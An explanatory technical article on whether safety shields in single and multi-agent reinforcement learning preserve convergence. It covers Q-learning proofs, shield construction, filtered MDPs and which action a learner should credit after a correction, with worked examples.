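# Do algorithm-agnostic shields preserve convergence in multi-agent reinforcement learning?

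## What is a shield, and what would it mean for learning to converge?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time in a shared environment. Common examples are warehouse robots, rescue drones and self-driving cars. An agent that has to crash to learn not to crash may damage itself or injure someone. One remedy is a shield, a component outside the agent that checks each action before it reaches the environment and blocks or replaces any that would violate a safety specification.

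Shields are appealing partly because they need no access to the learning algorithm, which makes them "algorithm-agnostic". But agents learn from the results of their actions, and a shield changes those results by filtering the actions. Researchers have proved that some learning algorithms converge, which roughly means that with enough experience the algorithm settles on a good way of acting. Preventing crashes does not guarantee that such a proof still holds behind a shield, and the answer for a single agent does not carry over to a group.

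### One learner and several

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process (MDP). Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The rules $P$ and $R$ stay fixed, although the agent does not know them. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, and the agent looks for a policy that maximizes its expected value:

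$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

Q-learning is one way to find such a policy. The agent keeps a table of estimates $\hat Q(s,a)$, each a guess at the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. When the action leads to state $s'$ and reward $r$, the agent moves the old guess part of the way towards a new one:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\hat Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\big].$$

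Here $\alpha$ is the step size. With finitely many states and actions, and under conditions on $\alpha$, the estimates converge with probability one to the true optimal values. Policy-gradient methods skip the table. They describe the policy by adjustable parameters $\theta$ (the weights of a neural network, say) and shift $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return $J(\theta)$:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big],$$

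which in practice makes an action more probable the better it has paid.

A Markov game extends the MDP to $N$ agents. Each agent $i$ has its own actions and its own reward function $R^i$, and both the transitions and the rewards depend on the joint action $a=(a^1,\dots,a^N)$. The expected return of agent $i$, written $V^i$, therefore depends on everybody's policy, and there is no longer a best policy for agent $i$ taken alone. The usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies $\pi^*$ from which no agent gains by deviating alone. For every agent $i$, every state $s$ and every alternative policy $\pi^i$,

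$$V^i_{\pi^{i,*},\,\pi^{-i,*}}(s)\ \ge\ V^i_{\pi^{i},\,\pi^{-i,*}}(s),$$

where $-i$ stands for all the other agents. As Zhang and colleagues note, a finite discounted Markov game always has such an equilibrium, but it may have several. If all agents share one reward, the natural goal is more ambitious: the joint policy with the highest return for the team.

### How to build a shield

Shields came to reinforcement learning from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from a safety specification, a rule of the form "something bad never happens", written in temporal logic. Any violation of such a rule can be detected after finitely many steps, so a small automaton can follow the run step by step and enter an error state as soon as the rule is broken. In one example,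 an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. The tank must neither run dry nor fill up, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

The shield also needs a coarse model of the environment. The model can leave out rewards and exact probabilities, as long as it covers every safety-relevant outcome that could follow each action. For the tank, the model only needs to include the fact that between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second and that an open valve lets in between 1 and 2.

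The specification and the model together define a two-player safety game. One player is the environment, which picks the next observation from those the model allows. The other stands for the learner and picks an action, and it wins if the play never enters an error state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes how to solve the game by working backwards. The procedure first marks all the error states, then repeatedly marks every state from which the environment can force the play into a marked state, until no more can be added. The unmarked states form the winning region, and the shield allows an action if and only if the next state is certain to be in that region.

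Because of the backward marking, the shield intervenes well before a violation occurs. Once opened, the valve may add 2 litres a second for three seconds while nothing flows out. Opening it at 93 litres can therefore bring the tank to 99 at most, but opening it at 94 can bring the tank to 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. A shield is called permissive if it intervenes only when safety requires it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their construction is permissive relative to the model, meaning that for every action it blocks, there is some environment consistent with the model in which that action leads to a violation with positive probability.

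*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extends the construction to several agents. The second player in the safety game now represents all the agents together, and its moves are joint actions. The running example is a corridor of six cells with two agents, blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4. Each can move left, move right or stay. An agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching cell 1 or cell 6 and −1 for a collision. The model behind the shield records only the distance between the two agents. When blue is directly to the left of orange, the specification forbids three joint actions, written with blue's action first: (stay, left), (right, stay) and (right, left).

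Suppose the agents choose (stay, left), which would make orange run into blue. The shield sends (stay, stay) to the environment instead, and orange receives a punishment of −1 because its action was corrected. The shield has to change as few agents' actions as possible, and (stay, stay) changes only one. But (left, left) also changes only one, and in that case blue would make room for orange and be punished instead. The rule allows either correction, so whoever builds the shield has to choose which agent is punished, a choice that doesn't arise with a single learner.

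### Before or after the choice, one shield or many

A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield, such as the corridor shield, lets the learner propose any action and then either passes it on or replaces it, so the executed action may differ from the proposed one.

A post-posed shield is easier to attach to an existing algorithm because it only overwrites actions, while a preemptive shield requires an algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that common methods such as proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning have versions that accept such a list, and that integration can be difficult without one of these versions. However, overwriting makes it less clear which action earned the reward, so someone has to decide whether to credit the proposed action or the executed one.

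With several agents, designers must also choose how many shields to build. A centralized shield checks the joint action of all agents. It can use full information about what each agent is doing, but the computation needed to build it grows exponentially with the number of agents, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues failed to compute one for more than two agents on their grid maps. Their factored shields divide the state space instead. In the corridor, one shield covers cells 1 to 3 and another covers cells 4 to 6. To cross the border, an agent must leave one shield and join the other, and it stays where it is if either shield blocks the move.

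Both designs rely on communication while the agents act, because some shield must receive several agents' choices before any of them takes effect. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis remove that requirement in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by splitting a centralized shield into one shield per agent. Every combination of locally permitted actions must then be jointly safe, and each shield must be able to track its own internal state without information about what the other agents did.

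Agents lose some freedom when their shields work independently. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a small example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. A centralized shield allows (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). If each agent's shield instead permits only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does, neither agent can choose 1, and only (0,0) remains. If the team earns most from (1,0), the agents can never reach that outcome. The procedure of Melcer and colleagues permits more because it adds permissions one at a time. It in effect gives one agent priority, so agent 1 may choose freely and agent 2 must choose 0. This keeps (1,0) but rules out (0,1). If agent 2 had priority instead, the team would still lose its best outcome. In practice the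 loss can be small. In Melcer and colleagues' grid worlds, where two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions, the centralized shield permitted 23.30 on average and the decentralized one 22.07.

Agents that see little of their surroundings are harder to protect in this way. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) built local shields with memory and tested them with two agents on a 4×4 grid. Each agent saw only its own cell and a rough direction to its target. In about a third of runs, the more permissive shield reached a point where it could not guarantee that any set of actions was safe. A more cautious shield never reached that point, but both agents reached their targets in fewer than 5 percent of its runs, mostly because it kept them standing still.

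### What "agnostic" claims

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues call their shields agnostic to the choice of learning algorithm because a shield interacts with the learner "only via inputs and outputs". Agnostic here means that the shield's designer doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner uses. The safety game contains the specification and the coarse model, but no step sizes, networks or update rules, so the same shield can be used with a Q-table or a deep policy-gradient method.

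Alshiekh and colleagues wrote that their correctness guarantees were agnostic to the learning algorithm only "to an extent to be described precisely", and one of the assumptions they list is that the learner accepts the shield's internal state as part of its input. They used "agnostic" for the correctness guarantees and treated convergence separately.

It does not follow that the learner is unaffected. Write $\sigma(s,a)$ for the joint action that a post-posed shield executes when the agents propose $a$ in state $s$, and $\rho^i(s,a)$ for the punishment, zero if the shield leaves agent $i$'s action alone. For a shield without memory, the agents then face the rules

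$$P_\sigma(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s,\sigma(s,a)), \qquad R^i_\sigma(s,a,s') = R^i(s,\sigma(s,a),s') + \rho^i(s,a).$$

(If the shield has memory, $s$ also includes the shield's internal state.) These rules define a new Markov game, the shielded game. In the corridor, orange learns that proposing "left" next to a stationary blue agent keeps orange in cell 4 and incurs a penalty of 1. Without the shield, orange would have moved to cell 3 and collided. The algorithm runs the same code with or without the shield, but it learns from different data.

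Alshiekh and colleagues had already addressed the consequences of shielding for a single learner by treating the shield and environment together as one new MDP. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues offered no such argument for several learners. They observed that multi-agent algorithms lack convergence guarantees outside some special settings, because each agent's environment shifts as the others learn. They therefore called a full theoretical analysis of how shielding affects convergence "out of scope" and ran experiments instead, reporting that learning converged both with and without a shield.

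The review by Koenighofer and colleagues states that reinforcement-learning algorithms that converge on MDPs also converge in the presence of a shield, citing the 2021 multi-agent paper. This citation can mislead readers because the claim is about a single learner and the argument for it is in the 2017 paper, whereas the 2021 paper set the theory aside.

### Four things that go by the name of convergence

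Before asking whether a shield preserves convergence, we have to say which kind of convergence we mean. In one simple game, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a point from the second if the coins match, and loses one if they differ. Suppose the players take turns switching to their best reply, starting from (heads, heads). The second player switches to tails, the first follows, the second goes back to heads, and the first follows again. This returns them to (heads, heads), and the cycle repeats.

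In the most literal sense, learning converges when the policies settle: $\pi_t$, the joint policy after $t$ updates, approaches a limit. Here it never does. Yet each player shows heads exactly half the time, so the time average

$$\bar\pi_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t$$

does settle, and for each player it settles on an even mix of heads and tails, which is the Nash equilibrium of this game. Theorists often prove convergence in this weaker sense. The textbook by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keeps a separate symbol for the averaged policy, and with reason, since the policy the agents are actually running at any moment may look nothing like the average.

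The third sense, which most experiments report, is that the return curve flattens. If the policies settle, their averages settle too and the expected return levels off, but a level return doesn't imply that the policies have settled. The first player's winnings go +1, −1, +1, −1, so any plot smoothed over a full round shows a level line at zero even though the policies are still changing.

Convergence in the first three senses does not guarantee the fourth, that the limit is an equilibrium or an optimum. In the earlier example, the shields leave the two agents only (0,0). Their policies and the time average settle at once, and the return curve is flat from the first step, so the shields preserve convergence in the first three senses. But (0,0) is neither an optimum nor an equilibrium of the original game, because the team's best outcome was (1,0) and, without the shields, the first agent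 could raise the team's reward by changing its own choice.

The guarantee for single-agent Q-learning combines the first and fourth senses, because the estimates settle on the optimal values. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues offered evidence of the third sense, in the form of curves of accumulated reward per training episode. Both are called convergence, but a result of one kind neither confirms nor refutes a result of the other.

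### Safety does not wait for convergence

The safety guarantee depends on none of these. Alshiekh and colleagues say that it holds "regardless of how fast the learning process converges". In their proof, every action the shield allows keeps the play inside the winning region, however the learner chose it, so a learner that cycles forever is as safe as one that has settled.

Yang and Yoshida's tests included agents that do not learn and choose actions at random. On a 4×4 grid with two such agents, 72.7 percent of runs ended in a collision without a shield, and none did with one. When they trained agents by Q-learning under a shield on a smaller grid, the collision rate was zero from the first episode to the last. By contrast, in a grid-world test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent converged to a reasonable reward but violated the safety rule throughout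 training.

Some shields are designed to guarantee less than this. When no action is safe against every possible event, a designer can use a shield that allows occasional violations but keeps their probability below a threshold.

An absolute shield depends on an accurate model of the environment. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that shielding techniques typically assume the safety-relevant dynamics are known, which is seldom the case in practice. Melcer and colleagues went through several versions of their models, each with subtle but serious bugs, before they had accurate ones, even though they were modeling only two agents on a grid. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the safety game counts as won if the environment does something the model ruled out. Their water-tank example merges all such cases into a single "paradise" state, where every further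 move is winning, so the shield allows every action from then on.

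## Does a shield preserve convergence when only one agent learns?

A shield preserves convergence for a single learner as long as it always corrects actions by the same rule and the learner can observe the shield's memory. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that an MDP with a shield attached is another MDP, so an algorithm that provably converges on every MDP also converges on this one.

### The shield as part of the environment

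When the water tank is at 95 litres with the valve closed and the learner proposes to open the valve, a post-posed shield keeps it closed. An observer who didn't know about the shield would conclude that "open" has no effect at 95 litres. An MDP can include a rule like this, because its rules can be anything as long as they stay fixed.

To write this down, let $q$ be the shield's internal state and treat the pair $(s,q)$ as a single state. The shield may pick its substitute at random, so let $\sigma(b \mid s,q,a)$ be the probability that it executes $b$ when the learner proposes $a$, and let $\delta(q,s,b)$ be the internal state that follows. The combined MDP then has the transition rule

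$$P'\big((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\big)=\sum_b \sigma(b \mid s,q,a)\,P(s' \mid s,b)\,\mathbf 1[q'=\delta(q,s,b)],$$

where the last factor is 1 if $q'$ is the internal state that follows and 0 otherwise. A preemptive shield is simpler, because the combined MDP is then the old one with the unsafe actions missing.

This argument only carries over a convergence guarantee that the algorithm already has. Q-learning has one when it stores its estimates in a table, but Watkins and Dayan (1992) warn in *Q-Learning* that it may not converge correctly when the estimates are stored in another form. Alshiekh and colleagues used deep Q-networks, which store the estimates in a neural network, in two of their four test domains, so their convergence argument doesn't cover those two.

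### What the proof for Q-learning uses

The theorem of Watkins and Dayan concerns an MDP with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. Write $\alpha_n(s,a)$ for the step size when the learner tries action $a$ in state $s$ for the $n$-th time. If for every pair $(s,a)$

$$\sum_{n}\alpha_n(s,a)=\infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n}\alpha_n(s,a)^2<\infty,$$

then every entry $\hat Q(s,a)$ in the table converges with probability one to the true optimal value $Q^*(s,a)$. The step size $1/n$ satisfies both conditions. A constant step size fails the one on squares.

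The easiest way to see what each condition does is to follow the error, as Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993) do in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*. Let $\Delta=\hat Q-Q^*$. When action $a$ in state $s$ leads to reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the update of the table becomes

$$\Delta(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\Delta(s,a)+\alpha F,\qquad F=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')-Q^*(s,a).$$

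Now $Q^*(s,a)$ is itself the expected value of $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')$. The expected rewards therefore cancel, which leaves

$$\big|\mathbb E[F]\big|=\gamma\,\Big|\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')-\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big]\Big|\ \le\ \gamma\max_{x,u}|\Delta(x,u)|.$$

So an update moves an entry's error, on average, towards a value at most $\gamma$ times the largest error in the table. If $\gamma=0.9$ and no entry is off by more than 10, the updates move the errors towards 9 or less. Once the whole table is close to that, they move the errors towards 8.1 or less, and so on down to zero. This shrinking requires a discount factor below 1. It also requires the rules $P$ and $R$ to be fixed, because the rewards cancel only if the learner's data come from the same rules that define $Q^*$.

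The remaining conditions deal with randomness, since a single reward and a single next state can lie far from their averages. Bounded rewards limit how far, and the condition on the squared step sizes makes the noise die out. The condition that the step sizes themselves add up to infinity keeps the learner's estimates from settling before they reach the right values. With step sizes 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the initial guess would keep half its weight forever.

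That same condition requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, since a finite number of step sizes can't add up to infinity, as Regehr and Ayoub (2021) remark in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*. Watkins and Dayan considered this their most important condition and conceded that it is strong, but no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one.

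Most of these conditions still hold when a shield is added. A shield with finitely many internal states keeps the combined MDP finite, bounded punishments keep the rewards bounded, and the learner still sets its own step sizes. Trying every action infinitely often also becomes safer, because a learner behind a post-posed shield only has to propose dangerous actions, not execute them.

A shield can, however, keep an agent from returning to some states. Suppose a robot can safely leave a storeroom, but the only way back crosses a forklift's path. The shield forbids that return trip, which an unshielded robot would have made. Unless training sometimes restarts in the storeroom, the robot never tries the actions there again, and its estimates for them stay unfinished.

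On-policy algorithms, which learn only from the policy they are following, require more checks. Singh and colleagues point out that a convergence proof for these algorithms has to specify the exploration in more detail than a proof for Q-learning does, because the updates depend heavily on the actions taken.

### Why the replacement rule has to stay constant

The probabilities $\sigma(b\mid s,q,a)$ in the combined MDP do not change during training. Alshiekh and colleagues explicitly require this of post-posed shields, though they allow the substitute action to be random and to depend on the environment's state, the shield's state and the learner's proposed action. Their own shield meets the requirement by choosing an "arbitrary but fixed" safe action for each situation.

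A small example shows what can go wrong otherwise. There is one state, and $\gamma=0$, so only the immediate reward counts. Action $a$ is safe and earns 1, action $b$ is safe and earns 2, and action $c$ is unsafe. The learner credits each reward to the action it proposed and uses step size $1/n$, so $\hat Q(c)$ is the average reward it has received after proposing $c$. If the shield always replaces $c$ with $a$, this average is 1. If the shield replaces $c$ with $a$ or $b$ with equal probability, independently each time, the average tends to 1.5. In both cases the learner faces an ordinary MDP.

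Now suppose the shield replaces $c$ with $a$ once, then with $b$ twice, then with $a$ four times, then with $b$ eight times, and so on, doubling the block length each time.

| Proposals of $c$ so far | Substitute in the latest block | $\hat Q(c)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a$ | 1.00 |
| 3 | $b$ | 1.67 |
| 7 | $a$ | 1.29 |
| 15 | $b$ | 1.67 |
| 31 | $a$ | 1.32 |
| 63 | $b$ | 1.67 |

Each block is longer than all the earlier ones combined, so it outweighs them in the average. The estimate is exactly 5/3 after every block of $b$ and approaches 4/3 after successive blocks of $a$, so it never converges.

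This example violates the assumption that a fixed rule generates the data, even though the rewards are bounded, the table is finite, the step sizes are suitable and the learner can try all three actions as often as it likes. Regehr and Ayoub rework the original 1992 proof, and the only outside result they rely on, the Robbins–Monro theorem, concerns a running average of samples that must all have the same expected value. Here the expected value is 1 in some blocks and 2 in others.

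In this example, the shield disrupts the Q-values but not the greedy choice, which remains $b$ throughout because $\hat Q(b)$ is 2 and an average of ones and twos can't exceed 2. That is partly luck. Suppose the shield needlessly replaces $b$ with $a$ whenever the learner chooses $b$, but still substitutes $b$ for $c$ in alternate blocks. Suppose also that a safe action $d$ earns 1.5. As long as the learner keeps trying $c$, its greedy choice then switches between $c$ and $d$ forever.

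A constant rule is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. A shield that switched between $a$ and $b$ at every proposal would still allow convergence, since the average reward would tend to 1.5. So would a shield that changed for a while and then stopped, because the old rewards gradually lose their weight. Engineers wouldn't deliberately use the doubling blocks, but they do correct faulty models halfway through training, and some shields learn while the agent learns. In these cases, the guarantee applies only once the shield settles.

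### Why the learner has to see the shield's state

Because of the three-second rule, the tank's shield has to track when the valve last moved. Suppose the learner observes the water level but not how long the valve has been open. At 50 litres it proposes "close". The shield allows this if the valve opened four seconds ago and overrides it if the valve opened one second ago, but the learner records both outcomes in the same table entry. Their average depends on how often the learner reaches 50 litres with a freshly opened valve. As with the alternating shield, this average drifts, but here the drift comes from the learner's own policy changing as it learns.

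That is why Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the learner takes the pair $(s,q)$ as its input, which makes its table larger. They acknowledge that shields can become relatively large, and the safety game for this tank has 602 states.

They also identify a case in which the learner does not need $q$. If the specification only restricts what may happen at each moment, such as "the robot never touches a wall", it does not require the shield to keep track of the past. If the state of the environment also determines the state of the coarse model, then $q$ adds no information to $s$. By contrast, one of their test robots may not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, so its shield has to count those steps.

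Safety requires none of this. To inherit the convergence proof, however, someone may have to widen the learner's input.

### Converging to the best safe policy

A shield that replaced every action with "stay where you are" would satisfy both conditions. The learner would converge, but to a useless policy. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh et al. (2025) work out what else a shield needs for the learner to converge to a good policy. They call it a safety filter because they define it on the original environment, which may have continuous states, rather than on a coarse finite model. In the terms used so far, their filter is a post-posed shield without memory.

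Some states are failures that must never occur. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of failure-free states in which some policy can keep the agent forever with certainty. It serves as the winning region. An action is safe in a state of $\Omega^*$ if every next state it could lead to is also in $\Omega^*$. A perfect filter $\phi$ executes the learner's proposed action if it is safe, and otherwise replaces it with a safe one. The filtered MDP is the environment the learner experiences when $\phi$ is in place, where proposing $a$ in state $s$ has the consequences and reward of executing $\phi(s,a)$.

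The theorem assumes that training starts inside $\Omega^*$, that the environment has fixed rules and fixed, bounded rewards, and that a perfect filter exists and doesn't change over time. It also requires some technical conditions for continuous spaces. Under these assumptions, the agent never leaves $\Omega^*$, whatever the algorithm does. Any algorithm that converges on discounted MDPs with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered MDP, it also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return that any never-failing policy can achieve in the original environment, when run there through the same filter.

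The convergence claim is the argument of 2017 again, and Oh and colleagues add the caveat that the algorithm's requirements on step sizes and coverage must also hold in the filtered MDP. The optimality claim is the new part. As the learner's proposal ranges over all actions, the executed action ranges over exactly the safe ones, since nothing unsafe gets through and every safe action passes unchanged. Hence, for any estimate $V$ of the value of the next state,

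$$\max_{a}\Big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}=\max_{b\ \text{safe}}\Big\{r(s,b)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}.$$

The left side is the optimality equation for the filtered MDP, and the right side is the optimality equation for a planner limited to safe actions. Because of the discount factor, each equation has a unique solution, so the optimal values are equal.

The requirement that "every safe action passes unchanged" is permissiveness, and the convergence proof doesn't use it. If the shield in the one-state example always replaces both $b$ and $c$ with $a$, Q-learning still converges, but all three estimates go to 1 even though the best safe action earns 2.

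The tank's shield is permissive only relative to its coarse model, and its limit of 93 litres reflects the worst inflow in that model. If the real valve never let in more than 1.5 litres a second, opening it at 95 litres would be safe, since the level could reach only 99.5 litres in three seconds, but the shield would still forbid it. A learner using that shield still converges, but it never finds the best policy if that policy requires opening the valve at 95 litres.

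### When the filter itself is learned

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots. They trained a two-wheeled car on two tasks, with five random seeds each. In one task, the car drives to a goal past four pillars, inside a square wall. In the other, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle without crossing the wall.

Computing a perfect filter is impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions, and the car's observations have 72 dimensions in one task and 40 in the other. The researchers instead trained a fallback policy in simulation, together with a neural network that estimates how safe a state is. One filter relies on the network's estimate. The other simulates up to 100 steps ahead and allows the proposed action only if the fallback policy could afterwards bring the car to a stop, which is known to be safe.

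The filter that simulated ahead allowed no violations in either task. The filter that relied on the network allowed some, but fewer than either constrained policy optimization, which limits the expected amount of violation, or ordinary soft actor-critic training with episodes that ended at a violation. These counts cover only the training of the driving policy, which was allotted 100,000 or 150,000 steps. The fallback policy had already trained for two million steps.

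The filtered agents earned at least as much as the others. Oh and colleagues take the flat return curves and the small differences between seeds as support for the convergence claim. A stable return is the weakest sort of convergence, because it can be below the best achievable return. On the circle task, for example, ordinary soft actor-critic levelled off clearly below the agent whose filter simulated ahead. That agent never crossed the wall, so the ordinary agent's plateau was below the best safe return. The optimality claim also doesn't strictly apply to these runs, because nobody has shown that either filter allows every safe action.

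*ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) assumes even less, with neither a model nor a simulator. Its safety requirement is also weaker, since only the expected total cost of unsafe behaviour must stay below a threshold $d$. The agent's state includes a risk budget. A critic, a function trained to predict costs, estimates the lowest expected cost still achievable after each action. The shield compares these estimates with the budget before the agent picks an action. If the agent's mixture of actions would exceed the budget, the shield blends in the most cautious action until the mixture fits.

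How safe this is depends on the critic's accuracy. If its estimates are off by at most $\Delta_b$, the expected cost exceeds the initial budget by at most $2\Delta_b/(1-\gamma_c)$, where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. At $\gamma_c=0.99$, an error of 0.01 can add up to 2 to the expected cost.

The paper proves that, in deterministic environments, some shielded policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy with cost at most $d$, while its own cost exceeds $d$ by an amount that shrinks to zero with the critic's error. The shield therefore leaves a good policy available, but this doesn't prove that a given algorithm finds it.

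ProSh's budget update suggests why random transitions are a problem. Every possible next state receives the same surplus over its own minimum cost. When the next state is random, the best policy may need to save its surplus for the states where taking risks earns the most reward, and the update doesn't permit that. The shield also changes as the critic learns, so the product-MDP argument applies only after the critic settles.

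### How fast, rather than whether

Each of these theorems concerns the limit of learning, and a shield can considerably change how fast an agent learns without changing that limit. In the tank experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, tabular Q-learning and SARSA, a related on-policy method, both reached an optimal policy with and without a shield, but much sooner with one.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) found the same effect in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Their agents see only part of the environment's state, so the conditions of the Q-learning theorem fail even without a shield. The shield tracks the set of states the agent might be in and blocks any action that could be unsafe in at least one of them. The researchers tested it in six grid worlds with five deep learning methods.

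With REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, unshielded agents violated the safety rule in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, averaged over the six worlds. Shielded agents never violated it, and they generally learned faster. A maze with hidden traps illustrates why. Without a shield, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps, but with one it wanders for about 47 steps and reaches the exit, so it finds the reward it needs to learn.

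Telling the learner which states the shield considered possible also helped. Without that information, a shielded agent in the maze needed roughly 2,000 episodes to learn what an informed one learned quickly. Here, meeting the requirement that the learner see the shield's state made learning faster.

Carr and colleagues also removed the shield after 1,000 episodes. The agents committed 1,867 violations during the rest of training when the shield was removed abruptly, but only 27 when it was phased out gradually. An agent has no incentive to learn to avoid an action that the shield never lets it take. The theorem of Oh and colleagues likewise covers a policy only when it is used with its filter.

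A shield doesn't always speed up learning. REINFORCE did not always converge in these worlds, and two versions of deep Q-learning struggled to find the best policy even with a shield. In a world where the agent has to escape a faster robot, the shield rarely blocked moves that mattered. An agent moving at random reached the exit about 1 percent of the time without the shield and 8 percent with it, and training improved only slightly.

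## Does it matter what the learner is told when its action is corrected?

It does. An engineer can build a shield without knowing how the agent learns, but the learning algorithm determines which action should get credit for the reward after a correction. Some algorithms can learn correctly from either the proposed action or the executed one. Others update in the wrong direction when the executed action gets the credit.

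### What the learner can store

In the earlier one-state example, the safe actions $a$ and $b$ earn 1 and 2. If the shield always replaces the unsafe action $c$ with $a$, the learner has four options after proposing $c$.

| What the learner stores | Q-learning with a table | On-policy policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ with reward 1 | correct | correct |
| $a$ with reward 1 | correct for safe actions, but $c$ never gets an update | biased |
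| $c$ with a punishment | correct for the punished rewards | correct for the punished rewards |
| $c$ and $a$, each with reward 1 | correct, with two updates per step | biased if $a$ counts as a second sample |

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) give the basic rule that on-policy algorithms must store the action the learner proposed. Off-policy algorithms may store either the proposed or the corrected action, because they can learn from actions another policy chose and so can treat the shield as an expert whose choices they observe.

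Q-learning is off-policy, so it can update its estimate for $a$ from what happens after $a$, whether the learner or the shield chose that action. But if the learner stores only executed actions, it never updates its estimate for an action that the shield always blocks. Suppose every estimate starts at 5. With enough exploration, the estimate for $a$ falls to 1 and the estimate for $b$ to 2, but the estimate for $c$ stays at 5. The greedy learner therefore keeps proposing $c$, the shield keeps executing $a$, and the learner earns 1 when it could earn 2. In a longer task, this uncorrected estimate would also inflate the estimates for earlier states, since Q-learning takes a maximum over the next state's actions.

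One remedy is to take every maximum over safe actions only, but then the learner needs the shield's list of safe actions. The learner doesn't need this list if it stores $c$ with the resulting reward, because the estimate for $c$ then falls to 1.

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, found a related problem with continuous actions. They studied projection, where the shield executes the safe action closest to the proposed one. Suppose a robot chooses speeds $x$ and $y$ for its two wheels, and the true value of a choice is

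$$Q(x,y)=-(x-2)^2-10(x-y)^2,$$

so the robot does best with both wheels at speed 2 and loses a lot if the speeds differ. Safety requires $x\le 1$. A learner that ignores the limit proposes $(2,2)$, and the closest safe action is $(1,2)$, with a value of −11. The best safe action is $(1,1)$, with a value of −1. Gros and colleagues therefore recommend optimizing the learned values directly over the safe actions, both when the learner acts and when it computes its updates.

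Storing both the learner's proposed action and the shield's replacement can speed up learning. Alshiekh and colleagues let the learner rank up to three actions, and the shield executed the first safe one. If all three were unsafe, the learner could make four updates from a single step, one for each proposed action and one for the shield's replacement. In a 15×9 grid world with a moving opponent, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no punishments found the optimal path, while those that submitted one action or received punishments settled on a worse one.

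### A gradient with the wrong sign

A policy-gradient learner is less forgiving. Suppose it gives each action an adjustable score, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: 0.3 for $a$, 0.2 for $b$ and 0.5 for $c$. After each step, the learner raises the logit of the stored action and lowers the others. If $p$ is the vector of probabilities and $e_x$ has a 1 for the stored action $x$ and zeros elsewhere, the update is proportional to

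$$r\,\nabla\log\pi(x)=r\,(e_x-p).$$

Proposing $a$ or $c$ earns 1 and proposing $b$ earns 2, so the expected reward is $0.8\cdot 1+0.2\cdot 2=1.2$. For each logit, the correct gradient is the action's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds 1.2. In the order $a$, $b$, $c$, this gives

$$(-0.06,\ 0.16,\ -0.10).$$

The learner should propose $b$ more often and the other two less often. Storing the proposed action gives exactly this result on average.

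Now suppose the learner stores the executed action as if it had sampled that action itself. Action $c$ disappears from the data, and $a$ appears 80 percent of the time although the policy chose it only 30 percent of the time. The average update becomes

$$0.8\cdot 1\cdot(0.7,-0.2,-0.5)+0.2\cdot 2\cdot(-0.3,0.8,-0.5)=(0.44,\ 0.16,\ -0.60).$$

The sign for $a$ is wrong, and $a$ now gets a stronger push than $b$, which is the better action.

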